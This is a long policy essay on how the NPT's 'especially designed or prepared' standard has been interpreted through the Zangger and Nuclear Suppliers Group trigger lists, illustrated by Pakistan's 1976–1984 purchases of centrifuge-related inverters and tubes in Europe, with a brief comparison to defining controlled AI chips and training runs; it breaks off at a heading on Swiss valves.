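# The "especially designed or prepared" standard in nuclear export controls, and whether a similar test could define controlled AI hardware and training runs

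## The treaty phrase and the bodies that interpret it

"Especially designed or prepared" (EDP) is the test that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) applies to nuclear equipment in international trade. Equipment that meets the test may go to a state without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors monitor the nuclear material there. The treaty dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. The test depends on what an item, such as a pump or a metal tube, was made for, so one tube can meet it while another of much the same alloy and size does not. But the treaty does not define the phrase or specify whether to judge purpose by the maker's drawings, the buyer's plans or the object itself. Supplier governments began to fill that gap in 1971 and have not finished. The latest change to one of their lists dates from November 2025.

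### Article III.2

Under Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), each party undertakes not to supply certain goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material concerned. The rule covers nuclear material and "equipment or material especially designed or prepared for the processing ...".

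Special fissionable material means plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. Isotopes are versions of one element that differ in mass, and enriched uranium has a larger share of those two isotopes than natural uranium does. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, power stations run on 3 to 5 percent, and a weapon needs at least 20 percent and preferably more than 90, according to exportcontrols.info's *What is a Gas Centrifuge?*, a short summary that credits the enrichment company Urenco. Power-station fuel is therefore special fissionable material too. The purpose in Article III.2 is nuclear but need not be military, so a machine for making reactor fuel meets the test as fully as one for making bomb material.

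The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspection, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its safeguards glossary defines diversion to include the removal of material for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so a state cannot excuse missing material by leaving its use unexplained. Under Article III.2, a supplier may ship a centrifuge part, but the shipment "triggers" safeguards on the uranium that the receiving plant will process. Suppliers therefore call their lists of such items trigger lists.

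Other clauses favor a narrower definition. Article III.3 says safeguards must not hamper economic or technological development, and Article IV protects trade in equipment for peaceful uses. A broad reading of EDP puts conditions on ordinary industrial trade, while a narrow one lets a buyer acquire an enrichment plant piece by piece. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", although it does define a nuclear-weapon state precisely. Under Article IX, that is a state that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which can be applied without a committee to interpret it.

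### The gas centrifuge

Most disputes over the phrase "especially designed or prepared" have concerned parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Operators heat uranium hexafluoride, a solid uranium compound, until it becomes a gas, then feed it into a cylinder that spins around its long axis. The spinning pushes more of the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle richer in uranium-235.

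The effect is tiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *All Spun Up* explains that heat at one end of the cylinder multiplies it by making the gas circulate along the cylinder's length. The lighter fraction gathers at one end and the heavier at the other, and small fixed pipes called scoops draw them off. One machine still achieves little, so a plant links many thousands of them in cascades, with each machine passing slightly richer gas to the next.

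Barzashka and Oelrich's *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges* describes what the parts do. The rotor tube is the spinning cylinder. End caps close it at top and bottom and join it to its bearings. In one common design, the bearings are a pivot underneath and a ring-shaped magnet above that takes weight off the pivot. A baffle, a perforated disc that turns with the rotor, shields the isotope separation area from the area where the scoops work. A casing around these parts holds a vacuum, because the rotor's surface moves faster than sound and air would drag on it. The casing also has to contain the wreckage if a rotor bursts.

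Rotors burst because designers run them at high speeds to increase separation. In theory, a machine's maximum separation rises with the fourth power of the rotor's surface speed, so spinning the rotor 10 percent faster raises that maximum by 46 percent. Some engineers think the square is closer to what real machines achieve. The rotor's material limits its speed. For a thin tube, the top speed is v = √(σ/ρ), where σ is the material's tensile strength and ρ is its density. An aluminum alloy with a strength of 0.46 gigapascals and a density of about 2,800 kilograms per cubic meter gives roughly 405 meters per second, close to the 400 that Barzashka and Oelrich list for aluminum. They list 500 for maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, and 720 for carbon fiber.

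Centrifuge engineers want tubes that are strong for their weight, thin-walled and very precisely made. The Federation of American Scientists points out that builders of aircraft landing gear and rockets also want strong, light alloys, and better machine tools have made it cheap for them to demand high precision too. A tube made for another purpose can therefore suit a centrifuge.

### Two groups of suppliers

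Fifteen states that were actual or potential suppliers of nuclear goods began meeting in Vienna in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. In a paper for the NPT's latest review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) says they wanted to agree on what counted as EDP equipment and to set conditions of supply that kept commercial competition fair. The second aim helps explain the first, because a supplier that reads the phrase strictly loses orders to one that reads it loosely, so no state had much reason to define it alone.

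The members agreed on two memoranda in 1972, one for nuclear material and one for equipment, and the IAEA circulated them in September 1974. Together they make up the original trigger list. For exports to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, they require that the recipient keep the material out of nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on it, and apply the same terms to any re-export.

The Committee now has 39 members, decides by consensus, and describes itself as the "faithful interpreter" of Article III.2. Its founding members decided that their decisions would not be legally binding. Instead, each state declared to the others that it would implement the understandings through its own export laws. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) states that the understandings "have no status in international law". The letter that announced the latest list,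 in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), also leaves each government discretion over how it interprets and applies the procedures.

*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran with American heavy water. Seven suppliers met in London the next year, including France, which was outside the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the NPT. The group published its guidelines in 1978, using the Zangger trigger list as a starting point. It now has 48 participating governments, and since 1992 it has kept a separate list of dual-use items, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Since 1992 it has also set a stricter condition for exports than the Zangger Committee does, under which a non-nuclear-weapon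 state must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the export.

The NSG also works by consensus and has no more legal force. Its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) says that the guidelines are not legally binding, that each government decides on its own export licenses, and that the group makes no collective decisions about them. Reitmann notes that no one in the group checks whether members apply the guidelines correctly. Members tell one another when they refuse an export, so that the buyer cannot just try the next country. But Russia invoked exceptions in the guidelines to supply India with nuclear fuel and equipment, and China invoked one to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the exceptions did not apply, but the group had no way to overrule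 either government.

All the legal force therefore comes from national law. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce share the work of controlling nuclear exports, and Commerce handles dual-use items, according to the commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks entries from the NSG's trigger list with a T and those from its dual-use list with an N. The Zangger understandings are promises between governments, so a company that ships a centrifuge part without a license breaks British or American law rather than the understandings themselves.

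A seller who succeeds in calling a valve dual-use avoids two checks that apply to trigger-list items. *Closing the Gaps* (Schmidt 2005), written by a former chair of the Zangger Committee, describes both. For a trigger-list item, the receiving government gives the supplying government an assurance, and states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement, report the transfer to the agency. Neither happens routinely for a dual-use item, and the IAEA would usually have no means of learning where the item ended up.

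### Designed or prepared, and for what

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Especially Designed or Prepared (EDP)*, a three-page job aid for people who handle sensitive government property, gives one of the clearer readings of the phrase. It is guidance, not regulation, and it wrongly dates the NSG to 1978, the year of the first guidelines. Its examples are good, though, and each illustrates a different difficulty.

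The Department treats "designed" and "prepared" as alternatives. An item qualifies if its maker designed it for the nuclear operations in Article III.2, or if somebody later prepared it for them. The Department's example is a standard industrial valve with many non-nuclear uses. A user modified one in-house to fit a line carrying uranium hexafluoride through an enrichment plant, and the changes left it useful only there. The modified valve is EDP even though the original designer may not have intended it for nuclear use, so an official could not classify it correctly from the manufacturer's drawings alone.

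The Department also wants its staff to ask "EDP for what?" every time. A trash can might be made to fit an awkward corner of a reactor building. It would be especially designed, but it would have no part in processing, using or producing special fissionable material. For the same reason, the NSG's trigger list leaves out some items much more closely tied to nuclear weapons, including detonators, firing sets and tritium, a form of hydrogen with uses in weapons. A firing set made for a warhead has a very clear purpose, but the list covers equipment that handles special fissionable material, and a firing set handles none.

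The Department holds that an off-the-shelf product may be EDP when it meets a customer's specifications for a particular nuclear application, even if nobody designed or altered it for nuclear work. A valve that qualifies this way could be identical to an ordinary one sold to a dairy. This position is hard to reconcile with the NSG's own statement that dual-use items cannot be EDP.

The two positions are consistent if "prepared" includes the selection, testing and certification that a supplier carries out to fill a nuclear order. Some equipment is marked to show this work. Pumps and valves made to the nuclear section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, for example, carry an "N stamp", which certifies controls on materials, welding and inspection. The Department treats the stamp as a visible sign of EDP. Without a stamp or paperwork, an item's status depends on the order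 it fills, so the official has to find out about the customer.

Equipment that performs a listed function can be EDP even if no entry on the NSG's list names it. The Department regards the list as illustrative, partly because governments keep some items off it for secrecy and partly because lists lag behind technology.

### Design, end use and measurement

These examples combine several kinds of test. A purpose test controls an item because of what it is for, and can be either a design test or an end-use test. A design test depends on what the maker built or adapted the item to do, so a rotor tube made for a centrifuge meets it even if the buyer wants the tube for a museum. An end-use test depends on what the recipient will do with the item. The Zangger trigger list covers very pure graphite only if it is for use in a nuclear reactor, so a government has to find out where each shipment is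 going. A parameter test controls an item because a measured property passes a stated value, regardless of the item's purpose. For example, Zangger members may disregard their procedures for natural uranium if they send one country less than 500 kilograms in a calendar year, whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

A customs officer can apply a parameter test with a scale or a gauge, but a buyer who knows the threshold can order an item just below it. The purpose tests are harder to evade in theory, but they are also harder to apply because they require evidence of intent. Under an end-use test, the intent in question is that of the buyer, who has a motive to lie. "Designed or prepared" reads like a design test, but the catalog item shows how easily it can shift toward an end-use test.

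Proposals to license large AI training runs, the computations that produce or further train AI models, raise the same problem of definition. A licensing rule has to state which runs need a license and which chips count as equipment for them. A parameter test could cover every run above a stated size, measured in total FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A purpose test would instead depend on what the chip's maker built it to do, or on what the developer wants the model for. Like the centrifuge tube, many of the chips that train models have more than one use. They can also perform inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, and a manufacturer can truthfully claim to have designed the chip for either.

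## How the trigger list turns the phrase into controlled items

The original trigger list, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), had a single line on uranium enrichment equipment. It covered all equipment, except analytical instruments, that was "especially designed or prepared for the separation of isotopes of uranium". A clarifying annex defined this as the "major items of equipment especially designed or prepared for the separation process", which repeats the phrase it was meant to explain. A manufacturer with an order for thin metal cylinders could not have told from either sentence whether to apply for a license.

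The trigger list that Zangger Committee members adopted in November 2025 (IAEA document INFCIRC/209/Rev.6) has about 23 pages on uranium enrichment. It covers centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, and aerodynamic, chemical exchange, ion exchange, laser, plasma and electromagnetic methods, and lists parts down to valves and shaft seals. Other entries have changed too, and most of those changes widened the controls.

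| Item | 1974 list | November 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment equipment | One line and a one-sentence clarification | About 23 pages |
| Reprocessing equipment | Two kinds of item | Five kinds of item |
| Reactors | Excludes those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year | All fission reactors |
| Primary coolant pumps | Pumps for liquid metal only | Pumps for any primary coolant |
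| Zirconium tubes for reactors | More than 500 kilograms | More than 10 kilograms |
| Very pure graphite | More than 30 metric tons to one country in 12 months, for any use | More than 1 kilogram, for reactor use only |

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel and separate out its plutonium and uranium. In 1974 members wrote that only two items of reprocessing equipment met the EDP test "in the present state of technology": machines for chopping up the fuel and tanks for dissolving it. They evidently expected to add more.

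### Adopting a clarification

Members call their changes to the list clarifications because the Committee can interpret Article III.2 but cannot amend it. Each new entry therefore has to count as a fuller account of what the treaty phrase already covered. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), which includes the Committee's own history, describes four clarifications up to that year. Members agreed on the first in November 1977, to bring their text into line with the NSG's. They published more detail in 1984 on gas centrifuges, in 1985 on reprocessing, and in 1990 on gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. The 1990 list still had no items under its headings for two other enrichment methods.

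The name was already a poor fit in 1977, when members adopted text from the NSG that added plants for making heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. Some reactors use heavy water to slow neutrons, but a heavy-water plant neither contains nor produces special fissionable material. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that such plants fell outside Article III.2 and that adding them would modify the treaty by implication. They agreed to control the plants anyway under their NSG commitments, so the objection had little practical effect. It was still a serious objection, because if a plant qualifies on the grounds that a reactor needs its product, it is hard to say why the plant's own suppliers should not qualify too.

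Members adopt a clarification much as they adopted the original list. They agree on a text, notify one another and write to the IAEA's Director General, who circulates it. Twenty-three governments each sent the same letter for the revision in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994). In 2025 the Committee's Danish chair sent one letter for all members.

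According to Reitmann, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a Technical Experts Group of nuclear scientists and practitioners that drafts new entries and discusses dropping items that have become too widely available to control. A review of both NSG lists between 2010 and 2013 produced 54 amendments, according to the NSG's description of itself, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026. The NSG generally posts changes on its website each year and sends the IAEA a consolidated text every three years, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/254.

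The trigger list is in Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines. The current text of Part 1 appears to be *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), dated July 2023. In June 2026 the NSG's home page listed a July 2025 update to Part 2, the dual-use list, but no newer version of Part 1. National law follows with a delay. For example, changes that the NSG agreed in June 2012 and June 2013 reached American export rules through NRC (2014), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in July 2014.

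### Boundaries, features and numbers

The drafters of the Zangger list have several ways of fixing what EDP covers, and some demand much more evidence about purpose than others.

The trigger list defines the boundary of a reactor by function. A reactor includes everything inside or directly attached to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and any component that normally holds, touches or controls the primary coolant, the fluid that carries heat away from the core. A supplier that exports the whole set must meet the Committee's conditions, but one that exports a single item from inside the boundary must meet them only if that item has its own entry. Ten kinds of item do, including vessels, control rods and pumps. Governments may extend the conditions to anything else inside the boundary. An official can apply this boundary from a diagram of the plant, without asking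 what the maker intended.

The entry for coolant pumps combines the EDP phrase with typical features. A pump qualifies if its maker especially designed or prepared it to circulate a reactor's primary coolant, and a note adds that such pumps may have elaborate seals or heavy rotating parts that keep them turning. Because of the word "may", a pump without those features can still qualify. The note also covers any pump certified to the most demanding class of the engineering code behind the N stamp, or to an equivalent standard. Members introduced a certification test of this kind in 1994, when they extended the entry from liquid-metal pumps to all primary coolant pumps. The test gives officials a document to check, and few buyers would pay for nuclear certification they did not need.

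Other entries add numbers. Reprocessing plants store plutonium in solution, and too much of it in a compact tank can start a chain reaction. Engineers can prevent this by making the tank narrow, so that neutrons escape before they split more atoms, or by adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, to its walls. The entry for storage vessels therefore mentions cylinders no more than 175 millimeters across, flat or ring-shaped vessels no more than 75 millimeters wide, and walls with a boron equivalent of at least 2 percent. These figures reflect the physics of preventing a chain reaction, so a buyer who orders a wider tank to avoid the controls loses some of that protection.

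The 1974 list covered tanks for dissolving fuel only if their shape made them safe from a chain reaction, and the list in the IAEA's *Communication of 29 May 2014 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2014) still had that condition. The 2025 list covers these tanks whatever their shape. According to its note, a safe shape is not necessary because an operator can use small batches or a low concentration of fissile material instead. A plant could therefore have used an ordinary-looking tank that did not meet the old definition. The entry for storage vessels does not have the same gap, because it gives its numbers as features that a vessel "may" have.

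Compulsory numerical limits narrow an entry because an item must meet all of them as well as the purpose test. In 1990 the entry for frequency changers, which supply high-frequency current to centrifuge motors, required an output between 600 and 2,000 hertz, frequency control better than 0.1 percent, harmonic distortion below 2 percent and efficiency above 80 percent. A device made for a centrifuge plant but with an output of 2,100 hertz fell outside the entry. The current entry requires only an output of 600 hertz or more and frequency control better than 0.2 percent.

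The centrifuge section has changed in similar ways. The Nuclear Suppliers Group raised the maximum diameter of the centrifuges on its list from 400 to 650 millimeters during the 2010–2013 review, and the Zangger list now has the same limit. The entry for scoops, which in 1994 covered only pipes up to 12 millimeters in internal diameter, now has no size limit. The entry for rotor tubes, which became central to the dispute over Iraq, still combines the EDP phrase with limits on diameter, wall thickness and material.

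The drafters have thus tended to relax or remove numbers while keeping the words about purpose.

### End use, quantity and assembly

The trigger list entries for heavy water and graphite don't use the EDP phrase. Reactor operators use both materials to slow neutrons, and a batch made for a reactor may be indistinguishable from one made for another customer. The list therefore sets a purity threshold, and the government determines whether an export that meets it is "for nuclear reactor use".

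For graphite, the purity figure is itself a measure of usefulness in a reactor. Impurities spoil graphite by absorbing neutrons, and some absorb far more than others, so the list converts each one into the amount of boron that would absorb as much:

boron equivalent of impurity Z = concentration of Z × (σ_Z × A_B) / (σ_B × A_Z)

Here σ is an element's tendency to capture slow neutrons, A is its atomic mass, and the subscript B stands for boron. An impurity that captures a tenth as many neutrons as boron, gram for gram, is counted at a tenth of its actual concentration. The list covers graphite only if its impurities, weighted this way, total less than 5 parts per million and its density is greater than 1.5 grams per cubic centimeter.

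In 1974 the graphite entry was a pure parameter test, with the same figures for purity and density and no condition about use. It applied only to exports above 30 metric tons a year to one country. Members later added the reactor condition and lowered the threshold to 1 kilogram. The reactor condition makes the lower threshold workable because it lets governments examine even a small shipment to a reactor without also controlling a great deal of ordinary industrial trade.

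In an introductory note, the drafters concede that centrifuge parts that do not rotate are easy to make from common materials, even though they are especially designed. But a plant needs a great many of them, "so that quantities can provide an important indication of end use". The drafters use the same reasoning in the notes on gaseous diffusion and aerodynamic plants, but none of the notes gives a figure. Quantity is evidence here that an item meets the test, whereas the graphite threshold determines whether the rule applies at all. An official who sees an order for one part learns little, and a buyer who spreads 6,000 parts over several suppliers may keep any single official from seeing the full quantity. Two of the non-rotating parts, magnetic bearings and casings, were at issue in later sales to Pakistan, North Korea and Libya.

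A plant that converts uranium from one compound to another uses furnaces, kilns and distillation columns that would suit many chemical works. Under the trigger list, items that are not EDP individually can be assembled into systems that are, so the conversion entries name whole systems rather than parts such as kilns. A kiln maker therefore does not need a license, but a buyer can collect the system one piece at a time. NSG members acknowledge this problem in their 2023 guidelines, which state that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the controls, and that governments will "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts".

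### Isotope separation for any purpose

The suppliers set the purpose test aside in one area, the separation of stable isotopes. Hospitals, laboratories and manufacturers use these isotopes, which are not radioactive, and producers separate them with some of the same machines that enrich uranium. A company could truthfully say it designed a centrifuge for a medical isotope, and a strict design test would then leave the centrifuge uncontrolled even if it could enrich uranium equally well.

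The Zangger list therefore applies its enrichment controls to centrifuges, gaseous diffusion, plasma separation and aerodynamic processes whether the user plans to separate uranium or stable isotopes. For lasers, chemical exchange and ion exchange, the link to uranium depends on which element the plant separates, so governments judge each case. Equipment for electromagnetic separation is exempt from these extra controls.

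The drafters call the extra controls "complementary" to those on EDP equipment, and so acknowledge that the treaty phrase does not cover a machine built for medicine. They had to go beyond the phrase because, for these four processes, the maker's intention is a poor guide to what the machine can do.

### The changes of November 2025

The Committee's latest revision removes infrared absorption analyzers, which measure the deuterium content of material in a heavy-water plant, from the list. According to the letter to the IAEA, members deleted the entry because the analyzers in these plants are not especially designed or prepared for making heavy water. The list gives 28 November 2023 as the entry's end date, two years before the letter.

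The deletion is a rare precedent for what the phrase means. The analyzers clearly had a use in a controlled plant, but the members decided that this was not enough to make them EDP. That decision is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Department of Energy's view that an off-the-shelf valve can become EDP by meeting a nuclear customer's specifications. The deletion also shows that an item can stay on the list for years without meeting the standard for being listed.

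The other change is a new note at the head of the section that limits the control on deuterium and heavy water to exports for reactor use. The 1974 entry already covered deuterium only "for use in a nuclear reactor", but in the 2014 list the instruction that governments should determine the use of each export applied only to graphite. The new note clarifies the control by extending that instruction to heavy water and stating that material for other uses falls outside the section. It brings the Zangger text into line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, which had the same note in July 2023.

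The same revision adds three newer ways of making heavy water, two decades after engineers first demonstrated them in the early 2000s. The drafters note that almost all the equipment resembles what chemical companies use every day, except for a water-repellent, platinum-coated catalyst that has proved hard to make in bulk at a reasonable cost. They therefore wrote an entry for columns packed with that catalyst, with limits on material, pressure and temperature. The columns must be especially designed or prepared for "hydrogen isotope exchange", which is the physical process, so a supplier cannot escape the entry by saying its product is not heavy-water equipment.

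### Doubtful cases

Governments have had discretion over doubtful cases since the 1974 text, so the same valve could count as especially designed or prepared in one member state and as dual-use in another. The text also reserved their right to require safeguards on items outside the list. On the day the governments sent their letters, the American representative sent a second one noting that the United States already required safeguards on more items than the list named.

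The NSG, like the U.S. Department of Energy, calls its trigger list "illustrative", but it calls its dual-use list "definitive". The trigger list is illustrative because every entry rests on the treaty phrase, which can also cover unlisted items. The dual-use list has no such general phrase. Its entries give technical details, worded narrowly to cover only items the NSG considers "significant" and "controllable", so an item just outside the wording is not on the list. In 2004 the NSG added a "catch-all" for such items, an end-use test that lets governments control unlisted nuclear-related goods that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons program.

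### The importing states' objection

States outside the NSG complain that suppliers wrote these rules without them. According to the NSG's own summary, they are concerned that the group has tried to deny them the benefits of nuclear technology, or has imposed requirements on them without giving them a say. They have also complained of secrecy. The critics would probably put their concerns more sharply than the NSG does.

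The suppliers answer that they have always aimed to meet their own non-proliferation obligations while making peaceful trade easier. They say Article III.2 places the duty on "each State Party", so every exporting state must decide for itself what it may sell. They add that most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) are themselves major importers and must give the same assurances as anyone else. Few treaty parties have had requests for listed items refused, and almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. The suppliers defend closed meetings as a way to reach consensus and note that they publish the results. The NSG also publishes the reasons for recent changes to its trigger list, with a table comparing the old and new wording.

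Most of this reply concerns motives and effects and does not address the complaint about participation. A state may declare that it will follow the guidelines, but this gives it no rights in the group. To join, it should be able to supply listed items or at least have them pass through its territory, so a country that only buys has little prospect of a vote. Governments' discretion strengthens the complaint, because a buyer that studies the published list still cannot be sure which goods a supplier will treat as especially designed or prepared. But a group that gave every buyer a veto would have found it much harder to agree on broader entries.

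### Export reports to the IAEA

When states report exports to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol, they use a separate trigger list, the protocol's Annex II, which covers equipment and non-nuclear material. The European version, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other states, dates from the late 1990s. It requires each report on an export from the Community to identify the item, the quantity and the place where the recipient intends to use it. Inspectors can then compare what a supplier shipped with what the recipient has declared.

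The IAEA's Board of Governors has to amend the annex separately from the suppliers' lists, and the Zangger Committee's letter of November 2025 does not mention the annex, so it has probably fallen behind the lists. If so, a supplier may have to require safeguards before selling one of the new catalyst columns but not have to report the sale to the IAEA. An infrared analyzer would still be reportable, even though suppliers have decided that it was never EDP.

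## Pakistan's centrifuge purchases in Europe, 1976 to 1984

In the mid-1970s Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, began buying parts and equipment for a uranium enrichment plant from companies in Western Europe. Its centrifuge designs came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands for FDO, a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run the program. Pakistan's agents mostly avoided equipment that was plainly nuclear. They ordered inverters in Britain, steel tubes in the Netherlands and valves in Switzerland, all of which had ordinary industrial uses.

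### Grey areas

The suppliers had deliberately kept their list short. Britain played a large part in this, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991*, an online archive's summary of British Foreign Office papers from 1979. The drafters preferred items that officials could easily identify, such as complete reactors, and left out most coolant pumps and the casks used to ship spent fuel. Customs officers can recognize a reactor vessel, but they would need engineers to help them check for several hundred different parts. For enrichment, however, the list covered only "major items of equipment", which left it unclear whether smaller parts were controlled.

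Officials called the uncertain goods "grey areas". *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history based on British archives, quotes a British official who defined them in January 1979 as items "with respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field", and more sensitive uses within it. The official saw a choice between treating every export as suspect, which would penalize British industry, and accepting every reasonable-sounding end use, which would let some goods slip into weapons programs.

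Members of the NSG raised grey areas at their meetings between 1975 and 1977, but Stewart finds that they never seriously discussed controlling them. The group stopped holding full meetings after September 1977, when Khan's buyers were already at work. France would not require importing countries to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and it feared that developing countries would see further meetings as suppliers ganging up on them. The Carter administration was more interested in stopping reprocessing plants and put its effort into an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle.

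### Inverters from Britain

An inverter changes the frequency of an electric current. Mains current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, far too slowly for a centrifuge motor. A rotor 100 millimeters across with a surface speed of 400 meters per second, about the limit for aluminum, turns roughly 1,270 times a second, and a simple two-pole motor needs current of about that frequency. Elevators and many other machines use inverters, but only inverters with a high output frequency suit a centrifuge plant.

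British officials learned in 1976 that Pakistan wanted to buy centrifuge equipment. When a British diplomat raised the matter in Washington in March 1978, a State Department official replied that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. By then a German company called TEAM had already made one purchase for Pakistan. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told Parliament that equipment "specially designed" for a centrifuge plant had not needed a license at the time but now did (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978).

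Emerson, the British arm of an American electrical company, had a further order for 12 large inverters, worth £1.25 million. According to a news report summarized in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), Emerson refused to abandon the contract while the government investigated whether British export controls covered inverters. Benn's answer had not settled the question, because someone still had to decide whether these particular inverters were specially designed for enrichment.

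The news report said that the wording of the specifications suggested a nuclear application, but *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) records the argument that the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges. It also records the objection that a ban would be futile because Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier contract, engineers trained to maintain them, and enough information to have an ordinary electronics company make copies. Emerson's inverters might well have been "prepared" for enrichment under the U.S. Department of Energy's broad reading of EDP, but they probably would not have met a strict design test.

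Edmund Dell, Britain's trade secretary, doubted that export controls would prevent proliferation and worried about their effect on ordinary trade. But in an October 1978 letter quoted by Stewart, he accepted controls on inverters as "the only practicable way of preventing this export". He assumed that officials would refuse a license only if the inverters could be used, and were likely to be used, with gas centrifuges.

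From 9 November 1978, exporters needed a license for any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 hertz, according to trade minister Cecil Parkinson in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). As Parkinson described it, the rule had no condition about purpose, so nobody had to establish what Emerson's engineers had intended. The likely end use determined only whether the license was granted. The general rule also suited the diplomats, who planned to tell Pakistan that Britain had introduced a control on all frequency changers, without mentioning their specific suspicions, according to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023).

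The control came too late for some of the goods. *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarizes a reply in which officials had described a shipment of August 1978 as a common industrial power supply unrelated to the contract. Frank Allaun, the member of Parliament who had pursued the case from the start, said a year later that the shipment had turned out to be relevant to the weapons program. According to Hansard for 9 July 1979, Parkinson replied that he could not account for a decision by the previous government. Allaun said that a third of the order had reached Pakistan and that the rest was finished and still in the factory.

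In 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) reports that the company had lost money on the earlier contract, was willing to supply the new order, and knew how bad the sale would look if it became public. Officials agreed to assess the technical details and the possible end use. The frequency rule had at least given them a reason to examine the order before export.

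Britain could not stop Pakistan from ordering elsewhere, so it approached the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, which it believed made such inverters, and then six more countries it thought could make them. The National Security Archive (2011), which has published the American cables, reports that the British admitted to a "potentially serious loophole" in the NSG's list and asked the other countries to introduce parallel controls. Sweden worried about controlling goods that were not on the list. A West German diplomat considered his country's existing controls more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology there. In December 1978 the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main components it lacked.

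### Steel tubes from the Netherlands

The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979) examined Khan's activities for the Dutch government, which gave parliament an adapted version in February 1980. That version described the export of 6,500 tubes of a special hard steel as parts for a Pakistani centrifuge plant, but did not name the supplier. A law student in Tilburg, writing in a university newspaper, identified the supplier as Van Doorne Transmissie, a local company developing a new vehicle transmission, and put the number of tubes at 6,200.

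*The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague to Washington, records the company's defense. A spokesman said the order had come through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn. The manager, Hamstra, said the company had worked openly and had realized it needed a license only when customs officers at Schiphol airport returned about 300 tubes in September 1979. "They are very common tubes that can be ordered anywhere," he added.

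The strength of this defense depends partly on what the tubes were for. The student's article called them centrifuge casings. Casings do not spin and need no exotic material, so if the article was right, Hamstra's description of the tubes may have been fair. A special hard steel would make more sense for rotors. In either case, the size of the order suggested an enrichment plant, because few other buyers want several thousand identical hard steel tubes. The order also came through an embassy, which would be unusual for a machine shop.

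The government called the export a particularly grave offense, and the economics ministry said that Van Doorne had carried on despite spoken and written warnings. But a ministry official named Bouvey admitted to a visiting American diplomat that the Netherlands did not generally require licenses for steel tubing. Traders were supposed to recognize when goods had possible nuclear applications and apply for a license themselves. In effect, the Dutch were using an end-use test and relied on exporters to apply it honestly. Bouvey also expected difficulty in proving that the company had knowingly shipped the tubes for nuclear use, since much of the case was years old. His ministry had reprimanded the customs service for negligence.

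In early 1981 prosecutors opened preliminary inquiries into Van Doorne and FDO, Khan's former employer, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. FDO was believed to have sold Pakistan nine consignments. Sources told UPI (1981) that at least one allegedly contained material covered by the NPT and was sent without the required license. That allegation would have been simpler to prosecute than the tube exports, because Dutch law plainly required a license for the goods involved. A British minister told Parliament that the Dutch government had also begun to replace its list of nuclear items and add an entry for documents about the technology (Hansard).

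Another of Khan's Dutch suppliers, his university friend Henk Slebos, understood the gap well. In *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), Slebos recalls delivering everything from electronics to construction materials, "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in". He later told a court that Khan had described the project as a laboratory to enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi. Even if that had been true, equipment made for the laboratory would have met the treaty's test.

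### Valves and a feed system from Switzerland

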